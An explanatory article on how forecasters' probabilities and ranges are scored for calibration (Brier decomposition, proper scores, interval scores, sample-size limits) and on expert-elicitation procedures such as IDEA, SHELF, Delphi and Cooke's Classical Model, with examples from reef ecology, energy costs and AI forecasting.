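# Calibration in expert elicitation and stakeholder-written scenarios, with evidence from AI forecasting

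## What calibration is and how it is scored

Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities about unknown quantities or events. Analysts use it when they have too little data to estimate a probability directly, such as the chance that a new kind of valve fails or that a quiet volcano erupts within ten years. They record the questions, the answers and the method of combining them.

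A scenario is a narrative of how events could unfold, with or without a stated probability. Scenario writers include professional analysts and members of the public at workshops. Many are stakeholders, meaning people or organizations affected by the outcome or with an interest in it, such as workers, investors or the developers of a technology.

Expert elicitation and stakeholder-written scenarios both feed into assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence, where most of the events that worry people have never happened. There is a well-developed method, largely from weather forecasting, for checking how far to trust stated probabilities, but it can't be applied to a scenario that has no probability attached.

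### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

A forecaster can easily have calibration without discrimination. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives an even easier way to be calibrated, which is to predict with 50% confidence that a fair coin will come up heads. Calling a forecaster "well calibrated" therefore means little unless we also know how much the forecasts varied.

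Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, or ranges are too narrow, for the forecaster's actual hit rate. It is easily confused with a bias in one direction. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the paper in which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the field's best-known score, includes a record of 85 rain forecasts by a forecaster who overestimated the chance of rain across nearly the whole scale. Rain came only half the time when he had put the chance at 80% or more, which on its own would look like overconfidence. It also came just 10% of the time when he had put the chance between 20% and 39%, so those forecasts should have been closer to zero. An overconfident forecaster would have seen more rain than he stated at that end of the scale.

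### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o the outcome and N the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so runs from 0 to 2. Some authors still use it, which doubles every figure.)

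Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and 70 of them happen. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each event that happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each that doesn't, so the average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A forecaster who said 50% every time would get the same score. If the forecaster had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the squared calibration error, (0.9 − 0.7)².

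That subtraction works in general. As *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows, the calibration part of the score is the score of the forecasts as issued minus the score of the same forecasts after correction to the observed frequencies. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the full split in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and write n for the number in a group, f for the probability stated there, h for the share of its events that happened, and b for the base rate, the share that happened over all groups. Then:

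Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(f − h)² − (1/N) Σ n(h − b)² + b(1 − b)

The sum with (f − h)² measures miscalibration. The sum with (h − b)² measures discrimination and is subtracted because discrimination improves the score. The remaining term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which the forecaster cannot change. Much of the technical literature calls calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". The term "resolution" can be confusing because forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known.

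The table applies the split to four forecasters of the same 100 events, of which 70 happen. Two of the forecasters can tell 60 likelier events, of which 54 happen, from 40 less likely ones, of which 16 happen.

| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
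| 90% for the sixty, 40% for the forty | 0 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| 100% for the sixty, 20% for the forty | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.172 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is overconfident but still scores better than the perfectly calibrated one who said 70% throughout, because knowledge can more than offset the penalty for overconfidence. The uncertainty term is a natural benchmark because it equals the score of someone who always states the base rate. A useful forecaster should score below it, which requires discrimination to exceed miscalibration (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

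The split has weaknesses that matter for AI questions. When analysts work with real data, they usually sort the forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and the results depend on the bins they choose. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe analyzed 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature and found that with few bins the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score. Measured miscalibration also tended to rise with the number of bins, so two analysts can report different calibration figures for the same forecaster without either making a mistake.

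Mixing questions on different topics causes a deeper problem, because Murphy's formula assumes one kind of event, such as rain, with one meaningful base rate (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). In a tournament that covers elections, epidemics and share prices, the "base rate" depends on how the organisers worded the questions. Changing "Will the law pass?" to "Will the law fail?" leaves the Brier score the same but changes the discrimination and uncertainty terms. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging over the possible ways of grouping the answers. A comparison between forecasters who answered the same questions is therefore much more trustworthy than a calibration figure on its own.

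### Why some scores reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and states p. She expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her choice of p has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so her best move is to state what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score.

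Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One example is a rule that scores the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Brier saw the same danger in the verification schemes of his day, which encouraged forecasters to study the scoring system instead of the weather.

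Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, measured how far improper scoring rules can mislead forecasters. They took 16,015 air pressure forecasts from a University of Washington weather system that was overconfident, with a typical error 1.55 times as large as its spread implied. They then multiplied the spread by a range of factors to find the one with the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the spread. Under two improper rules, it was 0.05 and 0.02, which would have drastically narrowed a spread that was already too narrow.

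The guarantee of honesty holds only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. Someone who wants to finish first among hundreds of entrants may do better with extreme probabilities, because when only first place wins a prize, a mediocre score earns no more than a terrible one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's result against a reference such as the base rate to account for question difficulty, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, though, the gain from hedging fades as independent forecasts accumulate.

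### The logarithmic score, and scores for ranges

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved that strictly proper scores in general split into calibration and discrimination parts, as the Brier score does. In the worked example, always saying 90% gives a logarithmic score of 0.76 (using natural logarithms), and always saying 70% gives 0.61.

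The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge for probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, despite the tenfold difference in their forecasts. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. If 1% is the right probability, the expert who says 0.1% can expect a Brier score only 0.00008 worse per question than the expert who says 1%, a difference that no realistic number of questions would reveal. The Brier score therefore gives experts hardly any reason to get small probabilities right, and studies of catastrophes depend on small probabilities. The logarithmic score gives them more reason, but a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens brings an infinite penalty, which no record of good forecasts can offset.

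Experts often give ranges instead of probabilities, such as a span of years within which they are 90% sure a technology will arrive. The simplest check is the hit rate, which counts how many of these ranges contain the true value and should be about nine in ten. Roger Cooke's statistical accuracy score turns counts of this kind into a p-value. But an expert can easily game the hit rate by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one to get a result close to 90%.

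The interval score closes that gap by penalizing width as well as misses. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus, if the true value falls outside, 20 times the distance by which it missed. The multiplier is 2 divided by the share of values that should fall outside the range, here 10%. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range of 5 to 15 years for the arrival of a technology, and a more cautious colleague gives 3 to 25. If it arrives after 12 years, the penalties are 10 and 22, so the narrow range scores better. If it arrives after 18 years, the narrow range's penalty is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70, while the wide range's is still 22.

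Gneiting and Raftery showed by simulation that methods with nearly identical hit rates can score differently. Three methods each produced 100,000 ranges at the 95% level for an artificial series whose volatility kept changing, and each had a hit rate within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. The method that followed the true volatility had an average penalty of 9.55. The method that gave the same range every time, the equivalent of always stating the base rate, had an average penalty of 16.09. The third method had the narrowest ranges on average, but its average penalty was 10.64 because its range shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile.

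### How many outcomes it takes

A calibrated forecaster expects one in ten events given a 90% probability not to happen, so a forecast may have been sound even when the event fails to occur, though people tend to call it wrong. No single outcome can prove miscalibration unless the forecaster claimed certainty, but a failure is still evidence. Failures are twice as common for someone whose true hit rate is 80% as for someone whose rate is 90%, so one failure doubles the odds in favour of 80%. One success reduces those odds only slightly, multiplying them by 8/9.

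It takes many questions to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on every question, and an examiner wants a rule that wrongly flags a forecaster who is right 90% of the time in no more than 5% of cases. The binomial distribution gives the number of misses at which to flag a forecaster, and the chance of flagging one who is right only 80% of the time.

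| Resolved questions | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of accusing a true 90% forecaster | Chance of catching an 80% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 1.3% | 12% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4.3% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2.5% | 56% |
| 78 | 13 or more | 4.5% | 81% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4.0% | 87% |

The examiner needs 78 resolved questions, all at the 90% level, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fault. Ten questions are nearly useless, because a forecaster who is right 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting nine or ten right and appearing well calibrated.

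Ranking two forecasters can take even more data. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an article in the journal of the public forecasting website Metaculus, simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and others whose probabilities contained random noise. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. A win is some evidence of skill, but a tournament produces a winner even when the forecasters are equally skilled.

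These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they rarely are in practice. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r between its hits and misses, then N questions carry as much information about the hit rate as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions count as about nine, and adding more can never bring the total above ten. Questions about AI are prone to this problem. If an expert is asked whether systems will pass certain scores on twenty different tests by the end of next year, most of the answers depend on the general pace of progress. An expert who misjudges that pace will miss nearly all of the questions, and one who guesses it correctly by luck will appear highly skilled.

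### Distant outcomes and vague wording

Long-range forecasts about AI are hard to score for two reasons. The more obvious is that nobody can score a forecast about 2050 before 2050, though researchers have proposed substitutes for questions that never resolve. Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts ten or more years ahead for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found little he could learn from. Even the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement, which included questions up to 25 years ahead, had only a few ten-year results and no 25-year results when it appeared in 2005. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. So when someone cites a forecaster's good record to support a claim about the 2040s, the record almost certainly comes from short-range questions, and the claim depends on the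 assumption that the skill carries over to long-range ones.

A forecast that is worded too vaguely cannot be scored even after its date has passed. Some of the old forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection are easy to check, such as one from 1977 that put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. Others are not. A forecast from 1964 held that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines." Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and at nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast came true on a generous reading but failed on a strict one. Its makers gave no probability, as was usual in the exercises he examined. Adding one would not have made the forecast scorable, because the Brier score is calculated from an outcome of 0 or 1, and readers would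 still disagree about which to enter.

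## How experts' probabilities are elicited, and where overconfidence enters

In a careful elicitation, analysts settle the wording of the questions before any expert gives a number. Bias can enter through the wording, and also when analysts choose the experts, ask for their numbers, show them each other's answers, let them revise, and combine the results. Analysts follow different procedures, and Bojke, Soares and colleagues note that methods vary even within health care, which has several sets of guidelines.

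For example, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) followed all these steps in a study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, and then scored the answers. They asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities that agencies would soon measure, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

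### Choosing the experts

Analysts usually choose experts by reputation, qualifications or years of experience. This can fill a panel with people of similar training who make the same mistakes, and it assumes that experts with better reputations are more accurate.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested that assumption in six workshops with 123 experts from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The experts rated how well they and their peers would do on factual questions about their field, then answered five to ten of them. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction.

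The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, though. Their correlation with the size of an expert's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that higher-status experts came closer to the truth. Status may still be somewhat informative, since five of the six correlations after discussion are negative, with an average of about −0.2 across all six, and a score from five to ten questions is noisy enough to hide much of any real relationship.

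The reef study points the same way. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those whom their peers had recommended. Analysts therefore have little hope of picking the best person in advance by reputation, which is a good reason to recruit a varied group. (They can also test candidates on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.)

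### Wording the questions and asking for numbers

If an analyst asks for "the cost of solar power in 2030", one expert may think of panels and another of finished power stations, and their numbers will differ even if they agree on what each will cost. In the reef study, the agencies that collected the data checked the wording of the questions beforehand.

Background information can help to clarify a question, but it can also bias the answer. People often start from a number they have at hand and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An expert who sees last year's figure may give a range that stays too close to it. Hemming and colleagues therefore included past data only if it was public and the question would have been unclear without it. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists two other common biases at this step. Availability bias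 is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, such as a recent disaster. Representativeness bias is the tendency to rely too much on specific details and too little on the general background. The guide recommends writing down the reasons for every judgement so that others have a chance to spot the bias.

Analysts ask experts for a probability if the question is about an event, and usually for quantiles if it is about a quantity. A quantile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below, so the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles is a 90% range. Many analysts ask for the ends of the range before the best guess, to keep the best guess from acting as an anchor. This order takes no extra work, but it may not help much, since the three experiments in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* showed little benefit from it.

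### Feedback, revision and combination

After the first round, Hemming and colleagues showed each reef group a chart of its members' estimates. The groups discussed the differences remotely, and each participant then gave a second answer in private. The discussion introduces social pressure, and people may defer to a senior or forceful colleague or move towards the middle to avoid standing out. Private answers reduce that pressure, but a participant who has heard a famous professor's opinion can still be influenced by it.

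The last step is to combine the answers, and the choice of formula can create overconfidence by itself. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 30 and 40. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 20 to 30, which both experts think is very likely wrong. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a curve with two humps and a 90% range from a little above 10 to a little below 40, which represents what the group knows much better. The difference between the two methods is small when experts roughly agree and grows as they disagree more.

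### How narrow the ranges are

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth less than half the time. Professionals are overconfident too. When Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker asked advertising, petroleum and money managers about their own fields in 1992, the managers' 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time.

The size of the error depends on the level of confidence the analyst asks for. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. A likely explanation is that people have a "reasonable" range in mind and don't widen it nearly enough when asked for more certainty. If so, analysts get close to people's worst calibration when they make the standard request for a 90% range.

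Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample to expert overconfidence. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes them as particularly well calibrated, and Burgman and colleagues attribute their improvement with experience to the feedback they get. Their names are on their forecasts, and within days they have a clear answer about whether it rained. An engineer who estimates what a technology will cost in fifteen years gets feedback too late to use it.

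Energy technology provides one of the better tests of such long-range judgements. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' past forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also worked out what two simple models would have forecast from the data available at the time. In one model, Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. In the other, a version of Moore's law, they fall by a fixed percentage every year.

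Meng and colleagues found that the models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the models' central forecasts were closer. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', even though the experts had done worse on the 2019 costs. The sample is small, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a research centre's press release on the study, includes the researchers' warning that it covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. A general push for clean energy could make all six forecasts wrong at once.

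Wind power forecasts show how badly experts' ranges can miss. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, surveyed wind experts in 2015 and later compared their forecasts with actual costs up to 2019–20. Costs fell faster than even the experts' low-cost estimates, which they had given a 10% chance. Over five years, onshore costs dropped by an average of 35–46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the historical rate. The experts had little reason to expect that exact rate, but a 10% estimate should allow for such surprises.

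It may help to ask experts about something they know better than future prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much custom work each site needs. Analysts then use the records of similar technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost decline. When the method's developers tested it against past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is promising, but the developers already knew the past costs when they ran the test.

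### Two ways to change the question

The simplest remedy for narrow ranges is to let the expert choose the confidence level. In the four-step question of Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, the expert gives:

1. the lowest value the quantity could realistically take
2. the highest value
3. a best guess
4. the chance, in percent, that the range contains the truth

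An analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level, often 80%, by stretching or shrinking them around the best guess. If an expert is 60% confident in a range of 30 to 60, with a best guess of 40, a common rule multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of about 27 to 67. But if the expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, the right factor would be about 1.5, not 1.3, so the conversion itself can leave a range too narrow. In the reef study, participants saw their converted ranges and could change them.

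Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the four-step question on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists in three studies. On average, 68% of the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth, so the experts were still overconfident, but far less so than usual. The reef study used the same question and got 69% in its first round. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the question itself, because the earlier studies used different people and topics. Two of the three studies compared the four-step question directly with the standard three-step one. The four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range was 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing.

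The other remedy is SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates), which Haran, Moore and Morewedge introduced in 2010 in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. The analyst divides all possible outcomes into bins, such as 0–10% and 11–20%, and the participant spreads 100 percentage points of probability over them. The analyst then calculates a 90% range from the result. These ranges were wider than the ones people gave directly and contained the truth more often. The proposed explanation was that seeing every outcome makes people take the unlikely ones seriously.

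In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons suspected a simpler explanation. People given ten boxes may put a few points in each just because the boxes are there, even in those they think impossible. That would widen the calculated range without making them any less confident. Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. All participants made a best guess, some also filled in the boxes, and then all said how likely their guess was to be right or nearly right.

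Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier result, but in ten preregistered studies, filling in the boxes usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average, they gave themselves a 60.5% chance of being within five points of the true score, but they were right 37.7% of the time. Fans who filled in the boxes rated their chances about four percentage points higher than fans who only made a guess. The increase was about the same size in a study of 1,816 participants who estimated quantities such as the share of people who prefer Christmas to Thanksgiving, and it did not depend on whether they filled in the boxes before or after guessing. The later studies suggested that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe.

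Hu and Simmons replicated the wider ranges in most of the studies where they could check, so the dispute is over whether wider ranges count as a cure for overconfidence. An analyst who needs a range for a risk model may not care why it is wide, as long as it contains the truth often enough. But if a range is wide only because people fill empty boxes, its width reflects the form rather than the expert's knowledge. In the football study, the width of a fan's range barely correlated with whether she would bet on her guess (−0.05 for ranges that fans gave directly and −0.11 for those calculated from the boxes), while the correlation for the plain confidence questions was 0.28.

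These participants were members of the public recruited online, and specialists may behave differently. The evidence supports SPIES only as a way to get wider ranges. It doesn't support the claim that SPIES makes people less sure of their best guess, which matters if the same expert later advises a minister.

### Training people to be calibrated

Feedback may be what makes weather forecasters good, but attempts to train other people with it have had mixed results. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which telling people the right answer after each question did not improve their calibration, and neither did paying or scoring them with a proper scoring rule. The programmes that dominate the field combine expert teaching with personal feedback on calibration, and often need 100 or more judgements to measure how miscalibrated someone is. These results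 are consistent with weather forecasters learning from feedback. A forecaster who sees that her 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time knows what to correct, which she wouldn't know from being told only that she got one question wrong.

The 2026 experiment tested a cheaper method, in which people learn by seeing an AI system's probabilities. Its 300 novice participants judged the probability that white blood cells in images were "blasts", immature cells that indicate cancer when there are too many of them. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. They then practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, and afterwards made 120 judgements without help.

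Everyone practised with the same classifier, but three groups saw its output in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy because it had learned from human judgements. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and usually close to 0 or 100%. The third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious display improved calibration. Average miscalibration, measured by the first term of Murphy's formula, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in that group and barely changed in the others. At the start, almost half of all answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, although participants classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. The group with the cautious display gave fewer of these extreme answers afterwards. Its accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the other groups improved by nearly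 as much.

So participants seem mainly to have learned to hedge, and there is little sign that they learned which cells were difficult. Hedging helps an overconfident novice who judges hundreds of similar images, but it would hurt someone already cautious, and it may not carry over to an expert answering a dozen unrelated questions about the future.

Offering experts short training before an elicitation did not prevent overconfidence in at least one case. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* describes an elicitation in three African countries where experts were offered dedicated training sessions before their interviews. Every expert still gave overconfident ranges, with a statistical accuracy (Cooke's p-value) below 0.05. Many experts in an earlier US study did well individually, but that study was held in person, so the format, and not only the training,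 could explain the difference.

### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and tournaments

Most elicitations use groups of experts, and the main procedures differ in how much the experts may interact and in who produces the final number.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a coordinator's questionnaire without meeting each other. The coordinator returns a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, often with anonymous reasons. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The result is usually the median of the last round. Anonymity protects the group from dominant members, but experts may still drift towards the median just because it is the median, which increases agreement without adding knowledge. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments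 in 1999 and found that Delphi beat a simple average of separate opinions in 12 comparisons, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary group meetings, it won five, lost one and tied two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for a full probability distribution that the group agrees on. The experts meet with a facilitator and review the evidence. Each then privately gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves side by side, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on a curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Because the curve represents the observer's beliefs, an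 expert can accept it without giving up her own opinion. This last step is the method's weak point, because it is a negotiation that a confident speaker or a clumsy facilitator can distort. Hemming and colleagues object to treating consensus as the goal of an elicitation. SHELF has also been tested much less against known answers than Delphi has, partly because analysts tend to use it for quantities that nobody will measure soon.

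In IDEA, experts talk to each other, as in SHELF, but their second answers stay private and a formula combines them, as in Delphi. Analysts have since applied IDEA to cyber risks from AI. In the reef study, 58 of the 76 participants completed both rounds, in eight groups of five to nine. Of the 44 who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it. The ranges had not become wider, so the gain must have come from moving them closer to the truth.

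The rise from 69% to 77% is small, amounting to one extra quantity captured out of about 13. The eight groups all answered the same questions about the same reef, so their results are not separate confirmations. No comparison group revised its answers without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

Organizers of forecasting tournaments give hundreds or thousands of people the same resolvable questions, let them update their probabilities as news comes in, and score everyone. The best-known case is the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a series of tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. After each season, it selected roughly the top 2% of its forecasters as "superforecasters" and put them together in teams. They largely kept their advantage the following year, which is strong evidence of skill, because an advantage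 due only to luck should have vanished.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes the group's calibration as exceptionally high. The group's members credited selection, incentives and teamwork, and presented evidence that training also helped. The paper also notes that forecasters on Metaculus appear to have outperformed experts in infectious disease modelling on several COVID-19 questions. Most elicitations choose people by reputation, while tournaments choose them by their record, although that record comes almost entirely from short-range questions.

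The procedures are hard to rank because researchers have measured Delphi mostly by the error of the final estimate, IDEA by error and hit rate, and tournaments by Brier score. There is some evidence from all three in favour of combining several people's judgements. Burgman and colleagues found that the group average after discussion did about as well as the most highly regarded expert, or better, in their workshops.

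### When discussion spreads an error

Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from one expert to the next, but it does nothing about mistakes that all of them share. If each of N experts has a typical error s, and every pair of errors has correlation r, then the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

Discussion can make a group's average estimate less accurate even when it makes each expert more accurate. Suppose eight experts each have a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average then has a typical error of 6.2. If discussion lowers each expert's typical error to 9 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the average's typical error rises to 7.3. The experts' answers also lie closer together than before, so the group looks more certain.

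Discussion is most likely to help when some people know things that others don't, or when they have understood the question differently. Both conditions were likely in the workshops of Burgman and colleagues, where participants could settle the meaning of words and question each other's evidence. Individuals' average accuracy improved in all six workshops. In one, the experts with the highest status improved most after getting clarification and learning other people's opinions.

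Workshops can make experts less sure of their answers. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found that experts assessing risks to New Zealand bays gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it. Its authors take this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence. This is weaker evidence than a hit rate, because wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true value more often.

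The risk is greatest when all the experts rely on the same history and none has evidence against it. The wind experts of 2015 are a plausible example. If most of them expected costs to keep falling at the old rate, a discussion would have given each of them several more reasons to believe it. An analyst can reduce the risk by collecting private answers before anyone speaks, inviting people from outside the field, and publishing the spread of the first answers next to the final one. These steps won't reveal an error that all the participants share. A simple model fitted to past data is a useful check only if it doesn't rest on the same assumption.

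## Testing and weighting experts by questions with known answers

An analyst can use seed questions, whose answers are already known, to look for errors that a whole panel shares. These questions are the core of the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. The model is named after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

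### From ten answers to a weight

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure, which usually involves about ten seed questions:

1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question and every target question (the ones the study is really about).
2. The three quantiles create four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. The analyst counts how many of the true seed answers fall in each.
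3. If an expert's quantiles are right, the bins should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in the long run. The analyst measures how far the observed shares s are from these expected shares p with the relative information, I = Σ s ln(s/p). An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.
4. She multiplies I by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the expert's statistical accuracy. It is roughly the chance that an expert with correct quantiles would do at least this badly.
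5. She multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, a measure of how concentrated the expert's distributions are.
6. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The others get weights in proportion to the product from step 5.
7. She averages the experts' distributions for each target question, using those weights.

Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall into expert A's bins as 1, 4, 5 and 0. Then

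I = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053 = 0.075

Twenty times that is 1.50, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.68. Expert C has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside her 90% ranges:

I = 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

Twenty times that is 15.0, and her statistical accuracy is only 0.0018.

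The score also detects bias that a hit rate misses. If all ten answers fall between an expert's 5% quantile and her median, her 90% ranges have a perfect hit rate, but all her medians are too high. Her statistical accuracy is about 0.001, even lower than C's.

Informativeness measures how much an expert's distribution differs from a flat one over a range slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The score depends on more than width. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

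The table adds an expert B and a cutoff of 0.05, and assumes that each expert's informativeness is the same on every question.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.376 | 76% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 24% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0 |

Without the cutoff, C would still get less than half a percent of the weight. Statistical accuracy can vary over several orders of magnitude within a panel, while informativeness rarely varies by more than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges.

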